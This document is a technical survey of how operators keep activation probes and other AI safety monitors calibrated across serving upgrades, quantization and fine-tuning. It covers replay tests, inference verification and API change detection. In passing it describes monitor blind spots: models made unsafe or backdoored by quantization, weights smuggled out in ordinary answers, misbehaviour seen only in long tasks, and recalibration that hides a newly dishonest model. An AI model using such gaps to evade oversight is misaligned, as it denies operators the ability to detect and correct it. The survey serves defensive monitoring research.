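Before an upgrade, the operator saves several thousand ordinary conversations with the monitor's score for each. Saving the tokens as well as the text ensures that a tokenizer can't split the text differently later. After the upgrade, the operator makes two comparisons:

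1. Both stacks read the stored prompts and responses, and the monitor scores them. The text is identical, so a different score must come from the arithmetic, the weights or the software that captures the activations.
2. Both stacks write fresh responses to the stored prompts, and the monitor scores those. Any further difference comes from changed text.

If live alarms have risen by more than these comparisons can explain, the rest of the rise probably comes from traffic.

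Suppose, with invented numbers, that alarms rise from 1% to 3% of conversations after an upgrade. On the stored prompts, the old stack still gives a 1% alarm rate, while the new stack gives 1.1% with the stored responses and 1.2% with fresh ones. Arithmetic and weights then account for 0.1 points of the rise, and changed text for another 0.1. Because the stack accounts for only 0.2 of the 2 points, staff should read the flagged conversations before they change the threshold.

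If the old stack still runs, a third comparison can check this conclusion. The operator sends it a sample of today's prompts and counts the alarms. The table shows how the three results would point to different causes when the live alarm rate is 3%:

| Stored responses, new stack | Fresh responses, new stack | Today's prompts, old stack | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.8% | Traffic |
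| 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% | The numbers that the monitor reads |
| 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% | Changed responses |
| 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% | A problem that only today's prompts trigger on the new stack |

A text classifier running on a separate system can't produce the result in the second row, because it reads only the text. In the third row, the model may be behaving worse or only writing in a different style, and someone has to read the responses to find out which. The result in the last row could occur if, for example, the upgrade also raised the maximum prompt length and the stored prompts were all short.

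When the pattern in the second row occurs, changing one part of the stack at a time can distinguish a change in the arithmetic from a change in the weights. Duan's comparison of merged and separate adapters used this method.

### Comparing case by case

A rise from 1% to 1.1% might be chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, worked out the statistics for a similar problem, which is whether an optimized model answers fewer benchmark questions correctly than the original. They use a version of McNemar's test, a method from 1947 that counts only the cases on which the two systems disagree. Applied to a monitor, let $b$ be the number of conversations that raise an alarm only on the new stack and $c$ the number that do so only on the old one. If the alarm rate hasn't really changed, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so

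$$b \sim \text{Binomial}\left(b+c,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the operator replays 10,000 conversations and alarms rise from 100 to 110, because 20 appear and 10 disappear. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a real shift. Still, the paired comparison is much more precise than comparing the two totals. The standard error of the change in the alarm rate is 0.055 percentage points, compared with 0.14 if the operator treated the two rates as independent.

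Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with its KV cache and attention quantized. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, but a fall that large would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tests. Their test detects only losses in accuracy, whereas an operator should check a monitor for changes in both directions, since a drop in alarms may mean that the monitor now misses harmful cases.

They also recommend leaving out examples that are unlikely to flip, because these use computation without adding information. This let them shrink one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the flips. For a monitor, the useful cases are those with scores near the threshold. But a set of only these cases can't show the overall alarm rate, so the operator also needs a random sample.

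Scores contain more information than verdicts. Suppose rounding moves each score at random by about 0.01 standard deviations. Averaged over 10,000 conversations, this noise nearly vanishes, and a shift of 0.001 standard deviations shared by all conversations would stand out. An operator could therefore detect a shift long before it affected the number of alarms. The pattern of changes also helps identify the cause. Small changes in both directions suggest rounding, a common shift suggests quantization, and a few very large changes suggest that the software has assigned activations to the wrong request.

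A test on fresh responses needs a baseline, because two runs on the old stack will differ at temperatures above zero. The operator can get one by generating responses twice on the old stack and counting the flips between them. Kübler and colleagues found that scores often flip even when nobody has optimized the model, and they cite accuracy differences of up to 9 points in reasoning models after changes that should have been lossless. Fu and colleagues suggest that one run may be enough to estimate this noise, because an answer with many tokens of middling probability is more likely to change.

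### What the operator has to record

The old stack can reproduce its own activations exactly if the operator keeps good enough records. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, these must include the hardware, the software versions, the weights, the batch size at every step, and how prefill and decode are each split across GPUs. If the engine mixes prefill and decode in one batch, the records also need each request's phase and length. Unless the stack uses one of the few unpredictable kernels, an unexpected difference in the activations then means that the records are wrong or someone made an unlogged change.

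The study also roughly ranks the changes by how much they disturb the numbers. Quantization and number format disturb them most, followed by the attention software and then the GPU model. Batch size and the number of GPUs sharing a layer matter less. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, changed the activations of Qwen2.5-7B on an A100 by 1 to 5%, compared with about 1% for a change of batch size in Khatri's experiments. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, because that update contained no new kernels for the A100. Release notes can therefore help an operator decide which upgrades to test first.

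### What a replay misses

The test covers only behaviour that the stored prompts bring out. A behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10,000 would occur 100 times a day at a provider with a million conversations a day, but a random set of 5,000 prompts has a 61% chance of containing no such prompt. Adding prompts designed to invite deception or misuse helps catch the kinds of misbehaviour that staff have thought of. A new model that misbehaves only in long tasks, or only when it finds an unusual opportunity, could pass the test and still raise alarms in live use, which the operator would then wrongly blame on the traffic.

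A replay can also miss faults that depend on load. The cache fault in GLM-5 appeared only when engineers simulated heavy traffic, so a replay on a test machine with little traffic would have missed it. A replay would also miss a fault limited to a few old machines unless the operator ran the replay on each type of hardware.

The first comparison can also miss a hook that fails only during decode, because engines normally process a stored response as prefill, whereas in live use the monitor reads activations from decode. To catch such a failure, the operator can run decode as usual but force the engine to take each next token from the stored response. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* used this method to compare decoding under different conditions on identical tokens.

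### Inference verification with DiFR

Inference verification checks whether a provider used the model and settings it claims. Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR ("divergence from reference") to do this despite rounding noise. It needs the model's weights, so a company can check its own servers and anyone can check an open model, but customers can't use it on a closed one.

The method relies on how engines such as vLLM pick tokens. They add a random number to each token's score and choose the highest total. A seed determines the random numbers, so a verifier who knows the seed can generate the same ones. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished response through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is typically several times faster than writing the response. At each position, it then compares the token the provider reported, $c$, with the token that should have won:

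$$m = \min\left(\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_c + T g_c),\ m_{\max}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the random number and $T$ is the temperature. If the two tokens match, the margin $m$ is zero. If the expected token's total is 10.35 and the reported token's is 10.30, the margin is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. If the reported token's total is 7.35 instead, the margin is 3, which is much harder to explain. The cap $m_{\max}$ limits the influence of rare extreme values. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

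To set the tolerance, the verifier runs the model under several configurations that everyone accepts as correct, such as different GPUs, and records the margins. Karvonen and colleagues chose thresholds at which at most 1% of honest batches of tokens would fail. They also propose a simpler approach, in which the verifier deliberately makes a small change, such as storing the KV cache in 8 bits, and accepts anything that causes no greater divergence. This tolerance could be too loose for safety purposes, since Xu and colleagues found that 8-bit caches can weaken a model's refusals.

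A second version of DiFR compares activations. The provider multiplies each activation by a random matrix that reduces thousands of numbers to a handful, and sends the result with the response. The verifier does the same multiplication on its own activations and measures the distance between the two results. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with a tolerance wide enough to cover two types of GPU. The values are AUROCs restricted to false positive rates below 1%, and 0.5 still means guessing.

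| Fault | Text, 100 tokens | Text, 1,000 tokens | Text, 10,000 tokens | Activations, 4 tokens | Activations, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.506 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.998 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.507 |

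The text version needs more tokens because most tokens match even when something is wrong. Activations differ slightly at every token, so a few tokens are enough. But comparing activations can't detect a fault in how the engine picks tokens, so the activation columns for the wrong seed and temperature stay near 0.5.

The text version failed to detect the change in temperature only because the tolerance had to cover both GPUs. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, it needed only a few thousand tokens to detect the change. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that made the engine choose at random between the two best tokens 1% of the time. The average margin did not reveal the bug on this model, but a version that counted only the most extreme margins detected it within 10,000 tokens. This is about 25 answers of 400 tokens each, a negligible amount for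 a large provider.

A linear probe's score is also a projection of the activation, but onto one chosen direction instead of several random ones. The first half of the replay test is therefore similar to the activation version of DiFR. It is less sensitive to changes in general, but it measures the direction the monitor uses. An operator could run both tests on the same stored conversations. A large DiFR distance with unchanged probe scores would mean that the activations had changed without affecting that monitor.

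Cryptographic methods allow no tolerance. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof that a response is exactly what a fixed set of weights produces for a given prompt, seed and decoding policy. Such a proof would fail after a harmless change in rounding, unless the operator updated the specification to match. These proofs have also been slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

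### Detecting changes through an API

Users of a hosted model usually see only its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a comparison of two samples of text, one from the API and one from a trusted copy or from the same API at an earlier date. They counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If both samples come from the same model, answers should be as similar between the samples as within them. Written with $k$ for the similarity of two answers, the distance is

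$$D = \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,u)$$

where $y$ and $y'$ come from the first sample and $u$ and $u'$ from the second. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected quantization or watermarking 77% of the time, but it was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit models. Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

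Researchers later tried to get more information from fewer tokens. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) looks at how an API's answers rank among those of a trusted copy of the model. Of the methods compared, this test was the best at detecting a hidden system prompt that removes a model's restrictions, but none could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

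In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These vary from request to request, so the researchers average them and test whether the averages have changed. On their benchmark of small changes, the method reached an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. However, only 23% of the endpoints they reached return probabilities.

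*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts on which the model's two best first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each appear half the time, but if one token's score rises by 0.05, that token appears 99.3% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the same change would raise its share to 51.2%. The test reached an AUROC of 0.9 with five such prompts and three answers to each. The search found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. Rounding also changes the text most easily at near-ties, so this test is likely to react to harmless changes as well.

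Both teams monitored real services. The first recorded 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months. When it asked four providers about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two said they could not share details. In one case the tokens' text had changed but their probabilities had not, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. The second team found 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. According to a public changelog, one of these occurred because the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. The tests would flag a new GPU and a new model in the same way, and the 2025 paper states that its method cannot tell infrastructure changes from model updates.

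Two tests use other traces. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model picks each available tool. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) compares token counts. When its researchers secretly switched an endpoint from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o-mini, the difference from the expected count went from a constant 0 to values between −7 and 23. A method based on token counts should easily detect a new tokenizer but would miss quantization, which doesn't change the tokenizer.

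These tests are mainly useful to a monitor's operator when another company hosts the model. They can show that a rise in alarms coincided with an unannounced change, but the operator can't run a replay through a stack the host has already replaced.

### Why a changed stack is not a harmless one

Even if a test proves that the provider moved to a 4-bit model on the day alarms rose, the alarms may be correct. Quantization may have shifted the activations the monitor reads and caused false alarms, or it may have made the model less safe. A loss of safety is a realistic explanation, because some of Kadadekar's quantized models refused far fewer harmful requests. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until somebody quantizes it.

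The size of a statistical difference doesn't show whether the model itself has changed. Karvonen and colleagues used DiFR to check five public services that offered Llama-3.1-8B in November 2025. Three diverged clearly from the reference, but two of them used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers therefore treat a high score as a sign of a different specification, not of a worse model. A small difference can also hide an important change in behavior. If the token that begins a refusal is nearly tied with one that begins a compliant answer, swapping them gives the same tiny margin as swapping two synonyms.

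Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on programming problems and found only a moderate relationship. Distance explained 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between services. They made no such comparison for safety.

Only a comparison of the model's behaviour on the old and new stacks can show that a change is harmless. Reviewers can use the fresh responses from the replay test to check whether the model lies, refuses and assists with harmful requests as often on the new stack as on the old one, with capability questions as a control and a manual check of the scoring. If the monitor flags 2.9% of the stored conversations that staff have already found harmless when they are replayed on the new stack, the extra alarms in the replay are false and the threshold needs resetting. Some of the live alarms may still be real, so the operator can't dismiss them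 all just because most have an innocent cause.

Verification also can't detect misbehaviour by the correct model running on the correct stack. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of check to catch an attacker who has taken over a server and hides stolen model weights in ordinary answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers estimate that the check would slow such a theft at least 200-fold. The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate below 1% for this result, while its introduction gives 0.01%. The detector flags ordinary bugs as well as attacks, which the researchers count as an advantage, but an alarm doesn't reveal which of the two occurred. The method also doesn't protect against a model that leaks its weights as part of its normal behaviour.

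### Links to safety monitors

Nobody appears to have published a system that combines inference verification with a deception or harm monitor to explain a rise in alarms. A few recent papers combine parts of the two.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which monitors safety classifiers for drift, comes closest to such a test. It sets its alarm thresholds by replaying streams of conversations without drift, allowing false alarms on 30% of them. At that setting, it detected drift in all 100 test streams that contained it and raised false alarms on 14 of 90 that did not. The same procedure could test a serving change if the operator replayed each stream through both the old and new serving stacks.

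*ServeGuard* (2026) uses the weights to certify that an adapter stays within what an activation monitor can observe. It also proves a limit on how far certain changes can move any linear readout, including linear probes. An operator could use such a certificate to know in advance that an update can't shift a probe's scores by more than a known amount. So far it covers adapters on public base models, and the researchers measured its effects on task performance on only one model, which has half a billion parameters. They state that a model can pass and still be unsafe in ways the certificate doesn't cover.

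*KNOX* (2026) uses secure hardware to certify that every safety check ran before an AI agent took an action. Where a check relies on a judge, the certificate also records which judge was used, its input and its output. This certification would expose a monitor that had silently stopped running. It can't show that the judge's output was correct, which the paper leaves to testing.

An operator could build the missing combination of activation fingerprints and probe scores from existing tools. Undercurrent already captures activations inside vLLM, and the activation version of DiFR needs only a small fingerprint of them. If the operator stored that fingerprint with each probe score, a verifier could recompute both for a sample of alarms. If neither matched, the operator would first suspect a change in the stack or the weights. If only the fingerprint matched, the fault would be in the monitor's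 own software.

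## Recalibrating and repairing monitors after a change

Once a replay test has shown that a serving change disturbed the monitor but not the model's behaviour, the operator still has to repair the monitor. The simplest repair is to adjust only the probe's threshold. If the serving change has also made the probe worse at ranking cases, the operator has to correct the activations it reads or train a new probe.

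### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the operator runs harmless conversations through the new stack and picks the score that the intended share of those conversations exceeds. In the earlier Gaussian example, a shift of half a standard deviation raised the FPR from 1% to 3.4%. Raising the threshold by the same amount, from 2.33 to 2.83, restores the 1% FPR and the 75% catch rate.

The work lies in collecting enough harmless cases. If the true FPR is $f$ and the operator has $n$ independent harmless cases, the measured rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{f(1-f)/n}$. Estimating $f$ to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, therefore requires

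$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}} = 0.2f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2\frac{1-f}{f} \approx 96\cdot\frac{1-f}{f}$$

| Intended FPR | Harmless cases needed | False alarms among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 91 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 96 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 96 |

The operator needs nearly 100 false alarms, however rare false alarms are. A provider with a million conversations a day collects 96,000 conversations in under two and a half hours, but nobody can read that many to confirm that they are harmless. The conversations also have to be independent. If each user contributes ten nearly identical ones, the operator needs about ten times as many.

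Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method that guarantees a limit on false alarms. If $k$ of the $n$ harmless calibration cases would raise an alarm, the threshold is acceptable for a limit $\epsilon$ when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

For a limit of 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 harmless cases, none of which may raise an alarm. This limit holds only on average across calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce too many false alarms. A stricter guarantee holds for all but a chosen share of sets. To be 95% sure that the FPR is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 harmless cases with no alarms, or 96,000 with no more than about 80, according to an exact binomial calculation.

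Schirmer and colleagues tried the method on Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta, using conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into giving harmful answers. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits, but the monitor caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. The guarantee assumes that the calibration data come from the same distribution as live use. A serving change can break that assumption, so the operator has to collect the scores again on the new stack.

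The choice of harmless cases also matters. Anthropic found that a threshold set on public conversations can give the wrong rate, so real traffic is valuable. According to Kramár and colleagues, Google's harmless sets for its cyberattack probes included user traffic with personal details removed, as well as test questions and synthetic prompts written for other purposes.

The experiment with typos showed that a new threshold can't repair a damaged ranking, so the operator should also measure the catch rate on known harmful cases. This takes far fewer cases. About 290 are enough to estimate a catch rate of 75% to within five percentage points.

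### When the reference traffic contains the problem

Using the latest live traffic as the harmless set without reading it first is risky, even though nearly all of it is harmless. If the model has begun to misbehave, or attackers have arrived, that traffic already contains what the monitor should catch, and resetting the monitor on it can hide the problem.

Suppose a monitor's scores average 0 for harmless conversations and 3 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor catches 46% of harmful conversations. In the week of an engine upgrade, the model starts to misbehave in 0.5% of its million daily conversations, and alarms rise from 1,000 a day to about 3,300. Staff blame the upgrade and raise the threshold until only 0.1% of live traffic raises an alarm. Alarms return to 1,000 a day, but the monitor now catches only 19% of harmful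 conversations.

No monitor could do much better under that rule. If alarms may cover only a share $a$ of the traffic and a larger share $p$ is harmful, the monitor can catch at most $a/p$ of the harmful traffic, which is 20% here. Reading a few alarms before the reset would have prevented the mistake, because about 70% of the 3,300 alarms were real.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) measured the same effect on outlier detectors. Raising the share of outliers in the reference set from 1% to 5% lowered the false alarm rate from 2.7% to 1.6% and the share of outliers caught from 37% to 29%. With every outlier removed from the set, the detector would have caught about 41%. Deleting the most suspicious reference cases without checking them pushed the false alarm rate to 5.4%, above the intended 3%, because some of the deleted cases were normal. Deleting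 only the suspicious cases that people confirmed as outliers raised the share caught to about 35% and kept the false alarm rate at 2.2%.

Contamination can also build up gradually. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how tests that compare each new score with all earlier ones lose sensitivity after a shift, because the shifted scores join the comparison pool and make later ones look typical. An operator who recalculates the threshold every night from the past week's traffic runs the same risk. If the model slowly became less honest, its rising scores would raise the threshold too.

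Some papers state the condition that makes recalibration safe. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) requires calibration data from a trusted period in which the server is known to be benign, and it assumes that the prompts, model, hardware and serving stack stay the same afterwards. The guarantee covers only deviations that begin after that period. Every serving change therefore requires a new trusted period, at the point when the operator is least sure whether the server can be trusted.

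### Fixed reference data and paired runs

The operator can avoid most of this risk by recalibrating on conversations that staff collected and checked before the change. Those conversations are fixed, so they can't pick up newly dishonest answers or messages from new attackers.

Fewer conversations are also needed if the same ones are run through both stacks. Suppose the old threshold has a well-measured FPR of 0.1%, and the new stack removes a tenth of the false alarms and adds as many new ones. About 19,000 conversations are then enough to detect a one-fifth change in the FPR, while measuring the rate from scratch would take 96,000.

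Paired runs also work when some of the stored conversations are harmful. If 0.5% are harmful and the monitor flags 0.33% of the whole set on the old stack, the operator should pick the new threshold that also flags 0.33%. If the change shifts all scores by the same amount, this restores the old FPR and catch rate exactly, without anyone having to remove the harmful conversations. Forcing the flag rate down to 0.1% would repeat the mistake above.

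Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, built a continuous version of this check for language models that grade other models' answers. When the grades fall, either the product or the grader may have changed. Only a change in the grader can move the gap between its scores and fixed human labels for the same answers, so Li mixed 200 labeled answers into the stream, one for every five new answers, and tracked that gap.

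When the grader was actually switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one data set and in 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 fixed answers, inserted a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each data set. The switch made the grades more lenient, so it could not have triggered the alarm for a worse product. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered the grades, as a worse product would. At its most cautious setting, Li's method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first data set and in every run on the second.

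If the product and the grader change at the same time, the rule flags only the grader, and the operator discovers the change in the product only after fixing the grader and testing again. This weakness matters for safety because the same would happen with a safety monitor if an upgrade shifted the monitor's scores and also made the model less honest. Li tested graders that read text, but an operator could apply the idea to a probe by replaying fixed conversations through the served model.

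A fixed dataset also becomes outdated. Users begin to send longer prompts or ask about new subjects, and the stored answers don't reflect the style of an updated model. The operator needs to add recent conversations from time to time, after someone has checked them, and keep the old set for comparison.

### Mapping new activations onto old ones

When fine-tuning makes a probe stale, the model usually still represents the property but in a different direction. Duan tested a repair that exploits this without any labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, which gives pairs of activations $x_i$ and $x_i'$, and fits a matrix $A$ that turns the new ones back into the old ones. The simplest way to fit it is least squares:

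$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert A x_i' - x_i \rVert^2$$

The frozen probe then reads $Ax'$ instead of $x'$. For a linear probe this adds no work at run time, because

$$w^{\top}(Ax') + b = (A^{\top}w)^{\top}x' + b$$

and the operator can calculate the new weights $A^{\top}w$ once. The prompts need no labels, but there have to be enough of them. With 4,096 dimensions, a full matrix has 16.8 million entries and each prompt supplies 4,096 equations, so an unrestricted fit needs at least 4,096 prompts. The operator also needs the old model, or its saved activations on those prompts.

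Duan tried this on 216 combinations of model, monitor, layer and fine-tuning update. In 105 of them the probe wasn't stale enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111:

| Monitor | Combinations tested | Needed repair | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 54 | 51 | 51 |
| Harmful requests | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| High-stakes situations | 54 | 24 | 24 |
| Refusal | 54 | 9 | 9 |

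A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 and recovered to 0.71 would pass. But most of the measured repairs seem to have been far better. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harm probes ended slightly above their original 0.951.

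Two controls support the idea that the map reverses a real shift in the activations. A random rotation made the probes much worse, and so did a map fitted to shuffled pairs, in which the old and new activations came from different prompts. Duan also fitted the maps on prompts outside the test sets. More demanding repairs, from rescaling the scores to retraining on labelled data, were available as fallbacks, but no combination required them, so the experiment doesn't show when they would be worth the extra effort.

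The results are for AUROC, so an operator should still measure the FPR after realignment and reset the threshold if necessary.

Realignment could carry a risk similar to contaminated traffic. The map makes the new model's activations resemble the old model's on the same text. If the new model has started to plan deception when processing some of that text, a flexible map might remove part of the evidence. Duan's probes detected properties of the prompt, which an update can't change, so the experiment could not have revealed this problem. Nobody appears to have tested realignment on a model that an update had made dishonest.

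### Deciding which monitors to recheck first

A provider may run many probes on many layers and update its model often. Duan therefore trained a predictor to estimate how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. This includes the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes are in the old model's activations.

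Some of this is easy to predict, since fine-tuning does more damage than quantization and privacy probes are fragile. Duan therefore compared the predictor with simple tables of average losses. The comparison used rank correlation, where 1 means that the predicted order of losses is exactly right and 0 means that it is no better than chance. Each test left out one group entirely during training:

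| Left out of training | Best table of averages | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The gain was largest for unfamiliar families of updates, where an operator would have the least experience. It was smallest for an unfamiliar model, which is unsurprising because the study included only two models. If staff could recheck only 30% of the probes, they would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big losses by choosing probes with the predictor than by using the averages.

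Duan recommends using the predictor only to decide the order of checks. With a rank correlation of 0.7, a probe near the bottom of the list could still fail badly.

### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos tried to design a probe that needs less repair in the first place. An ordinary probe reads the activation's coordinates, which have no fixed meaning across models. An anchored probe instead reads how the activation relates to a fixed list of reference examples, or anchors. For an activation $x$ and anchor activations $a_1,\dots,a_k$, its input is the list of angles

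$$r(x) = \left[\theta(x,a_1),\dots,\theta(x,a_k)\right], \qquad \theta(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If an update rotated all activations in the same way, the angles between new cases and newly computed anchors would not change. The list has $k$ entries regardless of model size, so the same probe fits models with different dimensions. In the main version, which Bakker and Louizos call global, $x$ is one long vector of the activations from all layers, so the designer doesn't have to choose a layer.

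They trained such probes on one model and applied them unchanged to another, which is a much larger change than any serving update. Setting up the new model required running the anchors through it, but no labels from it. The table shows AUROC:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
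| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| The correct one of two TruthfulQA options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |

The average for TruthfulQA masks a failure on Llama-3.2-3B, where every probe from another model was close to guessing, although a probe trained on that model worked well. The mathematics probe also failed on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.52 compared with 0.79 for a probe trained there. On BeaverTails, transferred probes reached only 0.79, 0.63 and 0.58 on three newer models. Those figures are imprecise because at most 4.8% of these models' answers were unsafe.

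Transferring a probe also reduces detection at a low FPR more than it reduces AUROC. In a related test, probes predicted whether a model would judge its own answer safe. A probe trained on that model had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 99.5% of cases at a 10% FPR, while a transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.89 and caught 76%. Monitors on live traffic need an FPR much lower than 10%.

The tests on quantization and fine-tuning are more relevant to an operator who keeps the same model. Global anchored probes lost at most 0.003 in AUROC under INT8 and NF4 quantization. After fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B, they lost 0.033 to 0.042, while ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098. On Qwen2.5-7B, the anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.012 and the ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081.

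Some of the global probe's benefit may come from combining layers rather than from using angles. The global probe combined six layers, while the figures for ordinary probes are averages over six probes that each read one layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, anchored probes on single layers did worse than ordinary ones, losing 0.065 to 0.130. The update tests did not include an ordinary probe that read all six layers, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from combining them.

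Recomputing the anchors on the updated model did not reliably help either. It improved most of the single-layer probes but made the global probe worse in several cases. An operator can therefore keep the old anchor activations at first and compare them with recomputed ones on labelled data. Either way, the operator needs to check the threshold, because a high AUROC doesn't show that the scores have kept their scale.

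### Tests that alarm only when harm rises

All these repairs begin when somebody decides that a monitor needs checking. A continuously running statistical test could trigger that check, but an ordinary test produces too many false alarms if the operator repeats it after every new case. Li ran a standard test at the 5% level on a rolling window of grades, and it raised an alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

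Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long they run. One family, conformal martingales, ranks each new score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a run of unusually high ranks counts as evidence of a shift. *WATCH* (2025) develops a weighted version for monitoring AI systems. The basic method needs no labels, but a harmless change in quantization could trigger it as easily as a model becoming dishonest.

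Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that ignores harmless shifts. The operator first chooses a loss, for instance 1 for every wrong verdict and 0 for every right one. Labelled data from before the change give an upper limit $U$ on the old average loss. As labelled cases arrive, the test updates a lower limit $L_t$ on the new average loss and raises an alarm only when

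$$L_t > U + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate. If the old error rate is at most 3% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the test stays silent until it is confident that the error rate exceeds 5%. A change that moves every score but leaves the verdicts as accurate as before should not set it off.

The loss determines what an alarm means. If the loss counts the monitor's mistakes, an alarm indicates that the monitor needs recalibration. If it counts the model's harmful answers, an alarm indicates that the model or its users have become more dangerous. Disturbed activations do not affect this second kind of alarm.

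When the loss can change over time, the test tracks the average loss since the start, which can delay an alarm. If the error rate is 2% for the first 10,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 10%, the running average reaches 5% only after another 6,000 cases. An operator who knows the date of a serving change can start a new test that day, though each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. For changes at unknown times, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a method whose expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

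Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on simulated data and images, not on language models. In their test with a handwritten-digit classifier, moving the digit within the image was the only one of several distortions that consistently set off the test. People would probably find that distortion the least troublesome, so how serious a change looks to a person can be a poor guide to its effect on a model.

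The main obstacle is the need for true labels, although they may arrive late. Staff who review alarms label the false ones as part of their work, but nobody routinely reviews the conversations that a monitor misses. Harm is also rare, so even a single test at a fixed time would need about 10,000 randomly chosen, labelled conversations to have an 84% chance of detecting that harmful answers had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

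*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for human labels by having a model label most cases. The method uses the few human labels to estimate and subtract the labelling model's average error, so a poor labelling model slows the test but does not invalidate it. In the paper's language-model experiment, a small model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its error passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with one true label and 15 model-made labels per step, and at step 530 with the true labels alone. This improvement is small, and the task was answering questions, not detecting harm.

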